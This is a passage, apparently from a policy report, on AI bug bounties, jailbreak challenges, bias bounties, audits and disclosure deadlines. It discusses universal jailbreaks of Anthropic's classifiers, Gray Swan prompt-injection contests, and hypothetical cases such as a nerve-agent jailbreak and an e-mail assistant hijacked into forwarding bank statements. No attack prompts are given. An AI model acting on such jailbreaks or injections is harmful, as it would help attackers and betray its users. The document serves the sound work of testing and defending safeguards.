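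Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set such a narrow goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the ten questions would still have revealed worrying gaps, and an attacker with one purpose doesn't need all ten answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give a more recent example of why limited jailbreaks matter. In 2026, access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was reportedly suspended at the US government's direction within days of its launch, after somebody allegedly found a limited jailbreak for help with cyberattacks.

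In February 2025, Anthropic opened the improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and that another's method was borderline. It had promised $10,000 to the first person to answer all eight questions and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It also rewarded the other two, paying $55,000 in total.

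The defence's apparent success in the bounty is compatible with the apparent failure in the public challenge. If finding one universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour test would have about a 44% chance of finding none. This calculation assumes that everyone's hours were equally productive, and the two tests used different filters and questions. Even so, these results alone don't show that the prototype was stronger.

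Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers. The grader returned a refusal instead of a grade for about 1% of submissions. Anthropic calculates that running the grader again would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

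For the new filter, Cunningham and colleagues also counted partial successes. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. This partly answers Willison's objection.

| Safeguard | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
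|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| New filter, which reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version of the new filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks of the older system took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own estimates. The one that beat the new filter took 100 hours. This suggests an improvement, but two vulnerabilities are weak evidence. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk vulnerabilities, and chance alone would give two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The evidence for the two-stage version is stronger. The old rate would produce between ten and eleven vulnerabilities, and chance alone would give five or fewer only about 5% of the time. However, Anthropic changed the questions and the payment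 rules for that test, and attempts by the same person aren't independent.

The zero in the last row shows only how well the safeguard held up against the people who took part in the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final version, which flagged very little ordinary traffic, without finding a universal jailbreak. It also had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities of all the systems tested. The low rate is stronger evidence than the hours, because even if this version had been no harder to break than the one in the public challenge, testers would more likely than not have found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours.

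Gray Swan's 2025 competition had a prize pool of $171,800, with rewards for the total number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. That comes to less than $3 for each of the 62,000 successful attacks. Automated judges made the first decisions, and participants could appeal to experts at AISI and its American counterpart. Paying for quantity produced a large collection of attacks for later research, but it also rewarded people for repeating a template that worked. Under Anthropic's rules for universal jailbreaks, by contrast, people could work for weeks without producing anything that counted.

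Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a new prompt injection competition with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios each week until 2 November. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first competition, in 2024, contestants broke the weakest models within minutes and usually broke the best-protected ones within about a day.

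He also said that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. The best performer on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical preparation, and Gray Swan has had to work to keep its community of about 15,000 from shrinking. Fredrikson has a commercial interest in presenting the work as difficult but open to newcomers. Still, a smaller pool of testers would affect any measurement based on a contest, because if the best people stop entering, a safeguard will appear to have improved even when nobody has changed it.

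OpenAI runs its biology bounties by invitation or application. Participants must sign non-disclosure agreements, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave note cover all their prompts and findings. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI to report how many people took part, how long they spent and whether anyone succeeded. Without those figures, an unclaimed reward could mean that the safeguard is strong or that few capable people tried to break it.

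### The NCSC and AISI principles

The British government published its advice on these programmes before most of this evidence appeared. On 2 September 2025, the NCSC and AISI published *From bugs to bypasses*, which discusses how far vulnerability disclosure could be adapted to AI safeguards. Their advice covers both bounties and disclosure programmes. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the two organisations drew on the NCSC's existing disclosure toolkit and AISI's experience of judging the Gray Swan competition.

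They advise a developer to get its ordinary security management and disclosure procedures in order first, because otherwise it might mishandle the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists further principles:

- The programme should have a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what counts as success.
- The developer should review the safeguard itself, and deal with the weaknesses it finds, before inviting outsiders.
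- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

Most security teams would recognise this advice, but it has particular consequences for AI. In Anthropic's public challenge, two people answered all eight questions without meeting the definition of a universal jailbreak. Even with published guidelines, Anthropic chose to pay them more than its rules required. A developer that skips its own review may spend the first weeks of a bounty paying for jailbreaks its staff could have found quickly.

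The two agencies expect such programmes to help keep safeguards effective after release and to encourage researchers to report what they find. They also warn that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security quoted by Rowe, agrees that disclosure alone is not enough, and thinks the harder task is keeping defences up to date with attacks.

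The agencies didn't know what incentives participants would need, how open the programmes should be, or what else AI developers could borrow from cyber security. Their other open questions were how developers should deal with discovered weaknesses, how companies could work together on attacks that transfer between models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used. A jailbreak of a chatbot with no access to other systems might be a minor problem, while the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's network could be a disaster.

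Developers have made some progress on rating severity. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has published a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who would like similar scales for other dangers. How to deal with weaknesses is harder to settle in general, because a developer can remove a permission from an agent but can't remove a dangerous answer in the same way.

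### Can a bounty measure effort?

Critics of these programmes say that the rewards are too small and the results too secret. The public challenge paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work, or roughly $15 an hour across all participants, most of whom received nothing. If a universal jailbreak still took that much combined effort, even OpenAI's $50,000 prize would pay less than $14 an hour, and a prize would have to be about $370,000 to bring the average to $100. An expert who expects to succeed in 100 hours could earn $500 an hour from the $50,000 prize, if nobody beats her to it and the company accepts her result.

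A low reward can lead people to sell to other buyers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market. They also object that developers judge submissions against criteria that participants can't see. A company that advertises the strength of its safeguards has an incentive to decide that a successful attack wasn't serious.

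Geer's plan to outbid every other buyer wouldn't solve this problem if jailbreaks are dense. The company could keep paying large sums without ever buying the last one. His plan also relied on publishing each vulnerability bought, but publication makes a vulnerability useless only after vendors have fixed it and customers have installed the patch. A published jailbreak might still work if slightly reworded, or against another company's model.

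A bounty that will never remove every jailbreak can still be worth running, because a company can learn from it how much effort a jailbreak takes. People judge a safe the same way, by how long it would hold out against a burglar with good tools. Anthropic's figures of 27 hours for the older filters and 100 for the new one measure this effort, although the second comes from a single attack. Such measurements can help a company decide whether a safeguard is good enough for release, or whether a cheaper filter protects as well as an expensive one.

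Ordinary bug bounties measure effort poorly because hunters who find nothing usually report nothing, so the company cannot tell how many hours went into failed attempts. A platform that records every attempt, like the one Anthropic and Gray Swan used, lets the company count failed attempts as well as successful ones. These records make even a week of failed attempts useful to the company, which is an argument for paying people for their time as well as for results, as clients already do with conventional red teams.

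How well a bounty measures a safeguard's strength depends on how much effort went into breaking it. A company needs to know how many skilled people tried, how long they spent, whether they had automated tools, and what would have counted as success. Outsiders need the same information, so secrecy is a more serious problem than low pay for this use of a bounty. A company can learn from a secret contest, but nobody else can check its claim that the safeguard is strong. It could publish the totals without publishing the prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose regularly publishing figures on the number and severity of jailbreaks and on how long each developer takes to fix them.

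The time to fix matters because the difficulty of finding a jailbreak stops protecting people once someone publishes it. A jailbreak that took an expert 100 hours to find may take the next person two minutes to copy from a website. If the developer blocks it within a day, few people will have the chance to use it, but many more could if the fix takes six months.

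## Can bounties find discrimination and false answers?

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot knows at once that she has succeeded, because it answers a question it was supposed to refuse. Discrimination is harder to spot, and it can happen without an attack, which leaves a bounty hunter with no break-in to demonstrate. Suppose a benefits office's chatbot wrongly tells a woman who writes imperfect English that she can't claim housing support. She may not realise that the answer is false. Even if she does, her conversation alone doesn't show that the chatbot treats people like her worse, because native speakers get wrong answers too.

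Few organisations have paid for findings of this kind, even though discrimination and toxic content made up about a quarter of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to AI vendors. In *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) found five programmes, as of November 2024, that paid outsiders to report biases in AI. American organisations ran all five, and the largest prize pool was $24,000.

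### How many tests a comparison needs

Suppose the benefits chatbot gets 8% of answers wrong for people who write imperfect English and 5% wrong for everyone else. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call 80% power. She also accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. A standard formula gives the number of tests she needs in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.08 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.95] ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

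The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many tests.

The tester therefore needs about 2,110 answers, and someone who knows the benefit rules has to mark each one. At five minutes an answer, the marking takes about 176 hours. A lone bounty hunter rarely has that much time or expertise. If she stopped at 100 questions per group, she would have about a 14% chance of detecting the difference. In roughly a quarter of such tests, the chatbot would appear to treat the disadvantaged group no worse than the other.

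Comparing more groups takes even more tests. Six ethnic groups make 15 pairs, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. A common correction divides the 5% risk of a false alarm by 15, which raises the requirement to about 1,900 tests per group, or more than 11,000 in all.

Large differences are much easier to find. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, cites results for Face++, a facial analysis product from the Chinese company Megvii. Face++ misjudged the gender of 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. For a difference that big, the formula gives about 16 photographs per group. The formula is only a rough guide for so few tests, but an amateur with a few dozen photographs could have found the problem.

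A hunter can also save work by testing in pairs. She could write each benefits question once in fluent English and once with a learner's mistakes, keeping everything else the same. In the best case, the chatbot gets the learner's version wrong whenever it gets the fluent version wrong, and also on another 3% of the questions. About 260 pairs would then give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pairing only works when she can change the group and nothing else, which is easy with a name or a writing style but not with photographs of real people.

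### When people disagree about what is unfair

Most people would agree that a benefits chatbot shouldn't be less accurate for immigrants, but other differences are harder to judge. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play people of different races, gender identities and political views. Each group had 20 characters, and all of them chose between the same two actions in an everyday situation. In one situation, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while all the characters in the other political groups did. In another, every non-binary character made a name tag instead of taking a preprinted one.

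The researchers collected 506 situations with a statistically significant difference. The collection doesn't show how often such bias occurs, because they could generate up to three replacements when a situation showed no difference. With only 20 characters per group, they were also much more likely to notice large differences than small ones.

They then showed 500 Americans pairs of these cases and asked which case in each pair more deserved a bias review. When different people saw the same pair, they chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The group as a whole still had preferences, since 70 of the 306 cases ranked reliably high or low, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random. The low agreement may exaggerate how much people disagree about fairness, because people who must choose between two similar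 cases may pick almost at random.

The participants' explanations are more worrying for anyone who wants a panel to judge bias reports. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that the AI made women seem scared, while another thought the difference matched how women behave. Eight participants defended differences by appealing to their own stereotypes. Participants also gave the lowest priority to cases about gender identity, although the model repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as avoiding others.

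Alexander and colleagues recommend including people from the groups concerned and recording dissenting views. A security analyst triaging an SQL injection report, by contrast, is checking whether a stranger can read customers' invoices, and her opinion of the customers doesn't affect the answer.

### Twitter's bias bounty

Twitter, now X, had to turn judgements like these into a score when it ran the first bias bounty in 2021. In autumn 2020, users had complained that its automatic photo cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. The cropping relied on a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in an image. Twitter tested the model, confirmed that it treated people unequally, and in May 2021 began to show standard photographs uncropped.

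Twitter (2021) then invited the public to look for harms that its staff had missed, from 30 July to 6 August. It shared the model and the cropping code, and anyone with a HackerOne account could enter. Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams of Twitter's machine learning ethics team led the contest, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty, and warned that it would close any bias report sent to the security bounty as "Not Applicable".

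Each entry needed a written account of the harm, code that reproduced it and a suggested score. According to Kucenko and colleagues, harms from ordinary photographs earned more points than harms from doctored ones. A security bounty, by contrast, usually pays nothing for damage that occurs without an attacker. Denigration, stereotyping and under-representation earned more points than damage to a person's reputation, mental health or finances.

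Four judges then adjusted the points. They gave more for harms that were severe, affected many users, or were measured across several aspects of identity, such as race and age together. For ordinary photographs, they considered how likely the harm was, and for doctored ones, they considered how little skill an attacker would need. They also rewarded creativity and a well-supported argument.

| Prize | Winner | Finding |
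|---|---|---|
| First, $3,500 | Bogdan Kulynych | The model preferred slim, young, light-skinned and stereotypically feminine faces |
| Second, $1,000 | HALT AI | It rarely picked out people with white hair, and could crop out wheelchair users |
| Third, $500 | Roya Pakzad | It preferred Latin script to Arabic |
| Most innovative, $1,000 | Vincenzo di Cicco | It preferred emoji with lighter skin |
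| Most generalisable, $1,000 | Anonymous | Padding around an image could prevent cropping |

Kulynych, a doctoral student, generated realistic faces, changed features such as age and skin tone, and compared which versions the model ranked higher. This was a version of the paired test, which partly explains how one person could produce convincing evidence in a week. The results don't show how often the model cropped real users out of their photographs. In The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), Kulynych said there had been too little time for rigour and that his entry had plenty of limitations. He considered this a reasonable trade-off for finding harms early, before anyone had collected rigorous proof.

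The contest's main success was the breadth of its findings. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports entries about veterans, religious groups, disabled people and older people, groups that Twitter's earlier work had not covered. Some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning. The organisers found the scoring rubric the hardest part to design, because it had to be precise enough to compare entries and broad enough to cover harms they hadn't thought of.

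Kayser-Bril is less impressed in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*. Twitter received over 30 entries and rewarded five, although a member of its ethics team said the company would have needed a year to find the same biases. He compares the winners' average of $1,400 with an average of over $10,000 for a security bug. Curl and OpenAI paid far less than that on average, so the prizes weren't necessarily small by security standards. But a security bounty pays for every valid finding, while about 25 entrants to Twitter's contest received nothing, however good their evidence was.

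His argument about incentives is stronger. Customers may leave a company that leaks their data, and the law often requires the company to disclose the leak. The people harmed by a biased algorithm are often not the company's customers, and the agencies that enforce discrimination law had neither the money nor the skills to check algorithms. He also points out that Twitter opened a relatively unimportant algorithm but not the one that arranges users' timelines.

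Twitter planned to use the rubric in its own risk assessments. It was already abandoning automatic cropping, so the findings could change little in the product. Kucenko and colleagues found no later public bias bounty from Twitter and no other company that had run one on its own AI tool. The research firm Forrester had predicted that many large companies would run similar bounties in 2022. A company may fear that a bounty would look like an admission of bias, and a serious finding could require it to collect new data and rebuild the model.

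### The Algorithmic Justice League's recommendations

Twitter's contest became a case study for the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy organisation focused on harm from AI. In January 2022 the League published the main report on the subject, *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, by Kenway, François and colleagues. They reviewed the literature and interviewed people who run security bounties, including the heads of HackerOne and researchers who had worked on the Pentagon's programme.

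They found that some companies had already extended their bounties beyond security. Google and Facebook paid for reports of data abuse, and Rockstar Games accepted reports of systematic errors in the software that identifies cheats in its video games. Rockstar's programme therefore covered something close to false answers, since the software could wrongly accuse a player of cheating. No agreed way of running such programmes had emerged.

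AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022) summarises the recommendations, several of which concern what a company needs besides a bounty. Before offering one, it should have people and procedures that can assess reports of harm and act on them, which the League calls "digestive systems". A security team has programmers who can fix an SQL injection, but a company may have nobody responsible for a report that its model mistreats older people.

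The League also wants organisers to recruit a diverse group of testers, pay them fairly and provide training materials. It warns against admitting only computer scientists, since people who have experienced a harm may be the first to recognise it. It also asks for better protection of outside researchers and a guarantee that the public will eventually learn something about what they found. Bounty platforms earn their money from the companies they serve, which normally have the right to keep reports secret.

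These recommendations rest on interviews and on experience in security, because in 2022 there was only one bias bounty to study. Kucenko and colleagues report the League's more specific criticisms of that bounty. Twitter gave no credit or reward to the users who had first complained about the cropping, and it didn't publish the winners' scores, so nobody could see how the rubric worked in practice. It also awarded more points for harms to more people, which discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as transgender users.

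### Later bias bounties

Chowdhury went on to lead Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that has run several bias bounties. In its launch post for the first, the organisation said it planned to run ten over a year with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. By November 2024, Kucenko and colleagues had found three, each with about $10,000 in prizes.

The first, which opened in May 2024, used data from the 2023 DEF CON competition and had separate contests for bias, factuality and misdirection. Beginners looked for gaps in a dataset, proposed new categories to fill them and wrote five prompts in each category that made a model respond harmfully. Staff graded entries on how many prompts worked and how varied the prompts were. At the next level, participants generated data automatically. At the highest, they built a model to predict whether a prompt would cause a violation. The winners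 in each subject earned $800 at the beginner level, $1,000 at the next and $1,500 at the highest.

The next two contests were less like bug bounties because participants weren't reporting defects in a company's product. In one, they built software to recognise extremist images, then tried to fool it with altered pictures. In the other, which Humane Intelligence ran with the Indian Forest Service, they worked on choosing sites for planting trees and could enter an essay on fairness. These contests may train people to assess algorithms, one of their stated aims. A 2022 contest by the non-profit Bias Buccaneers also asked participants to build a model, in this case one that labelled synthetic faces by age, skin tone and perceived gender.

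In 2024, the US Department of Defense came closer to the original idea by inviting Americans to chat with a language model and find answers that discriminated against legally protected groups. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume senior officers were men, often replying "yes, sir!"

The department required no coding experience, but most winners across the public contests had a background in data, engineering or computing. Penn State's *Competition helps expose demographic and cultural biases in generative AI tools* describes a less demanding contest, a four-day "Bias-a-thon" in which students and staff only had to find prompts. But the DEF CON trial showed that a judge needs more than one striking output to conclude that a failure is systematic, and people without statistical training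 may struggle to provide the additional evidence.

### A bounty that pays for a better model

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a bounty in which every successful report includes a repair. The design applies to models whose predictions somebody can check, such as those that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan.

1. A hunter submits a group and a second model. The group is any rule for deciding who belongs, such as "borrowers under 25 who rent". The second model only has to beat the bank's model for that group.
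2. The organiser runs both models on held-out data, which here means borrowers' records that the hunter has not seen. Suppose the group makes up 10% of borrowers, and the bank's model is wrong about 30% of them while the hunter's is wrong about 22%.
3. If the improvement is too large to put down to luck, the organiser merges the models. The new version uses the hunter's model for young renters and the old one for everybody else. Overall error falls by a tenth of eight percentage points, from 20% to 19.2%.
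4. The next hunter tries to beat the merged version.

Groups can overlap, so an improvement for one group could undo part of an earlier improvement for another. A later hunter might submit a model that is better for self-employed borrowers overall but worse for those who are also young renters. After merging it, the organiser can check whether the young renters' error has risen and, if so, return them to the earlier version. That also lowers the overall error, so neither group loses what it gained.

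Payment depends on the size of the group and the size of the improvement, and the organiser can cap the total in advance. Suppose overall error starts at 20% and the bank accepts only submissions that cut it by at least half a percentage point. Because error can't fall below zero, the bank can accept at most 40 submissions. At $1,000 per point, it would pay the hunters at most $20,000 in total.

The framework guarantees that accepted submissions reduce error for the group and overall. If hunters keep finding improvements, the model's error approaches the lowest that any model could achieve with the same information, known as the Bayes optimal error. Error rates can still differ between groups. If young renters are harder to predict than other borrowers, even the best possible model will be wrong about them more often.

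The guarantee also depends on the data. Hunters learn a little about the held-out records each time the organiser accepts or rejects a claim, and could eventually produce models that fit those records by accident. The framework includes statistical methods to limit this. The framework can't correct records that leave people out or lack the information needed for a good prediction, although it can show where a company should collect more. Prejudiced records are a worse problem, because if a recruitment model learns from past decisions that favoured men, a hunter could earn a reward for predicting the prejudice more accurately.

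Small groups are again at a disadvantage. If a group makes up 0.5% of borrowers and a hunter cuts its error rate from 40% to 10%, the overall error rate falls by 0.15 percentage points. Another hunter could get the same reduction by lowering the error rate for half of all borrowers by 0.3 points. A payment rule based on overall error would pay both hunters equally, though the first change matters far more to the people it affects. The organiser may also have too few records from a small group to confirm the improvement.

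In a preliminary trial with 83 students in 36 teams, those who combined their own exploration of the data with automated methods did better than those who relied on algorithms alone. This supports the idea that people notice groups that software misses. The design would also address the maintainer Stenberg's complaint that reporters rarely help with the fix. But it requires each hunter to build a model, which excludes most of the people the Algorithmic Justice League wants to recruit. It is also not obvious how to apply the design to a chatbot whose answers can't be scored against a record of what happened.

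### Audits that name the companies

In an audit, researchers choose the groups and assemble the test cases before counting errors. The best-known example is Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ classified a person's gender from a photograph. They built a collection of photographs in which 44.6% of the people were women and 46.4% had darker skin. In other widely used collections, the share with darker skin was as low as 5.4%. With a share that low, a product could misclassify a third of the people with darker skin and lose less than two percentage points of overall accuracy.

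*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes how the audit borrowed from coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The auditors sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017 without saying which results belonged to which company. They named the companies publicly 52 days later, on 9 February 2018, and publicised IBM's updated results alongside their own. In security, a vendor that receives a report usually deals with one researcher, but here each company also knew that its competitors had received the same paper, which gave it a commercial reason to respond.

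All three released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. The researchers repeated the test in August 2018.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
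| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, the largest improvement of any group. The rates for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points, but they were already so low that there was little room for improvement. Only the research team had the test photographs, so the companies couldn't have improved their scores by training on them.

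In August 2018 the researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women, and Kairos's was 6.60% overall and 22.50% for darker-skinned women. These rates were similar to those of the other three companies before the first audit was published. This suggests that publicity led those three to improve, but doesn't prove it. The researchers had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so they couldn't compare rates of improvement, and they chose the two companies for reasons such as Amazon's sales to police forces.

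The improvement was also narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) reports a later audit with photographs of celebrities. By then Amazon had faced a public audit too. On judging gender, the task those public audits had tested, the gap between the best and worst groups was only 0.50 points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft, compared with 19.10 for Clarifai, another vendor. But Amazon and Microsoft still had large gaps on other tasks. A security team that finds one SQL injection should search the rest of the program for the same mistake, and these companies apparently hadn't done the equivalent.

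Some audits are far beyond what any individual could carry out. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, cites large-scale NIST tests of face recognition in which false positive rates (how often a system wrongly decides that two photographs show the same person) differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude.

However, an audit measures only the groups its designers choose. Gender Shades sorted people into men and women with lighter or darker skin, so it couldn't have found that a product worked badly for wheelchair users. Entrants in Twitter's bounty contest found that kind of problem because nobody had told them which groups to consider.

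### False answers and expert grading

An invented court case, like those in the filings McGregor and colleagues cite, is one of the easiest false answers to confirm, because a search of a legal database can show that the case doesn't exist. A bounty could handle such a report quickly. Checking whether a chatbot has described a real case correctly takes longer, because somebody has to read the judgment and may find that lawyers disagree about it. Neither kind of report shows how often the chatbot is wrong, which a law firm needs to know when deciding whether to use it.

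Humane Intelligence's factuality contest had the same limitation. It could give a developer a useful list of weak subjects, but not an error rate.

To measure the error rate, a company could draw 1,000 questions at random from those lawyers have asked its chatbot. Two lawyers would mark each answer independently, without knowing which system wrote it, and a third would settle their disagreements. If they found 80 wrong answers, the company could estimate the error rate at 8%, plus or minus about 1.7 percentage points. At ten minutes an answer, the first two lawyers would spend more than 300 hours marking, which no bounty hunter would do in the hope of a prize.

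The marking rules can affect the result more than the choice of questions does. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers state something false, and another 70 are accurate but leave out a filing deadline. The error rate is 5% if only false statements count and 12% if dangerous omissions count too. Before the marking starts, the company should decide whether to count these omissions as errors.

Experts will sometimes disagree, even with good grading rules. A question about unsettled law may have two defensible answers, and the right answer to a question about tenancy may depend on where the tenant lives. Graders should be able to mark an answer as disputed instead of right or wrong. A developer can then publish the share of disputed answers alongside the error rate, so readers can see how much of the result depends on the graders' opinions.

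### From a hunter's report to a measurement

A company can use both methods by paying hunters for leads and then measuring the most serious ones itself. A hunter who suspects that the benefits chatbot misleads immigrants could submit 30 paired questions and earn a small reward if the pattern looked plausible. The company would then run the full comparison with new questions and pay her more if the results confirmed the difference. This arrangement would fit an earlier proposal, cited by Kucenko and colleagues, to pay for valuable information even when no immediate fix exists.

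Paid reports are most useful for finding problems that affect groups and uses the company hasn't considered. They provide little evidence that a product treats everyone equally, and some laws require such evidence. New York City, for example, requires audits of certain hiring tools, and the audits must report impact ratios. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so an employer can't calculate it from a rejected applicant's complaint. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75, below the 0.8 that American regulators have long used as a warning sign.

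The company would still control the measurement, and could choose not to follow up a lead that might embarrass it. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), which reports a workshop on how queer people see bias bounties, describes company audits as often defensive responses to criticism. Participants saw a conflict of interest in a company running a bounty on its own system, and wanted the affected communities to own the programmes. They also raised a risk that security researchers seldom face. A tester who reports that a model treats gay men badly might have to disclose personal information to the company, and a leak of the reports could out him.

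## When should an AI flaw be disclosed, and to whom?

Many security researchers give a vendor a fixed time to fix a vulnerability, often 90 days, and then publish it whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, helped make 90 days common. People who test AI systems have no such convention. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Shayne Longpre, who helped design the FLARE-AI form, complains that people either e-mail a flaw discreetly to the developer and never hear of it again, or post it on social media to shame the company. He thinks neither ensures that anybody fixes the problem.

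### Why security researchers set a deadline

While the vendor works on a patch, secrecy protects users from attackers who haven't found the vulnerability. Users lose little by not knowing, because most of them couldn't do much about it without the patch. But if the vendor knew the vulnerability would stay secret, it might never finish the patch, which costs money and earns no credit. A disclosure deadline gives the vendor a reason to finish, because customers will soon learn about the vulnerability whether or not it is patched. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Arora and colleagues as evidence that disclosure makes companies release patches much faster.

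The 90-day disclosure deadline is a rough guess at how long a repair should take, and people who disclose vulnerabilities often choose other periods. The reasoning behind it assumes that attackers would benefit from the details, that the people at risk can't protect themselves without a patch, that the vendor can produce a patch in time, and that the patch will reach the people who need it.

### A jailbreak, a hijacked assistant, a hiring tool and a medical chatbot

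Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. Publishing the details would help attackers, since anyone could paste the prompt into the chatbot. The possible victims could do nothing with a warning, so keeping the jailbreak secret does them little harm. But publication could still be dangerous when the usual 90-day disclosure deadline arrives. The developer may have blocked the prompt and its close variants by then, but someone could still reword it or try it on another company's model.

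The researcher could keep the deadline but withhold the prompt, announcing only that the jailbreak exists, what kind of help it unlocked, when she reported it and whether it still works. This would embarrass a slow developer about as much as publishing the prompt, and would help a poisoner much less.

The ordinary rules work better for a prompt injection in one product, such as the e-mail assistant that forwards bank statements to a stranger. The developer can block that attack by adding an approval step. If the assistant runs on the developer's own servers, every user gets the fix at once, so 90 days may be longer than necessary. Users can also protect themselves by disconnecting their e-mail accounts. If attackers are already using the injection, the developer should tell users to do that immediately, even if it keeps the technical details secret until the fix is ready.

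This reasoning fails for a biased hiring tool. Keeping the flaw secret doesn't prevent misuse, because no attacker is waiting for the details, and the tool does harm every day employers use it. Suppose 2,000 women a week apply through the tool, and it rejects 5% of them because they are women. Over 90 days it would reject about 1,300 women, who might have challenged the decision if they had known about the bias.

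The vendor still deserves some notice, because the researcher may have made a mistake and a false accusation of discrimination could do serious damage. *Actionable Auditing*, for example, sent companies its results before naming them. But the vendor only needs enough time to check the claim, perhaps a week or two, and the researcher doesn't have to wait several months for a retrained model. Publication may not help an applicant who can't tell which tool rejected her, so much of the benefit depends on employers, lawyers and regulators reading the report.

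A chatbot that wrongly says two medicines are safe together endangers people who could protect themselves by asking a pharmacist if they knew about the error. The researcher should tell the developer at once, since it may be able to block that answer within hours, but she has little reason to delay a public warning while the developer works on the chatbot's medical knowledge in general. The warning needs careful wording, because a report about one pair of medicines could lead readers to trust the chatbot about all the others, or to stop taking something they need.

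Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (last updated in August 2026). When it finds a security vulnerability in a publicly available system, it generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of "behavioral flaws", such as flattery, manipulation or poor responses to people in a mental health crisis. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether the public would be safer knowing, for example because people could choose a better product.

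The policy counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but it defines a security vulnerability as something with a specific and feasible technical fix. It therefore doesn't clearly cover a jailbreak that the developer doesn't know how to block. This is probably the hardest case for any disclosure policy, because the researcher can't expect the developer to fix the flaw by a deadline.

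### Does publication help attackers more in AI?

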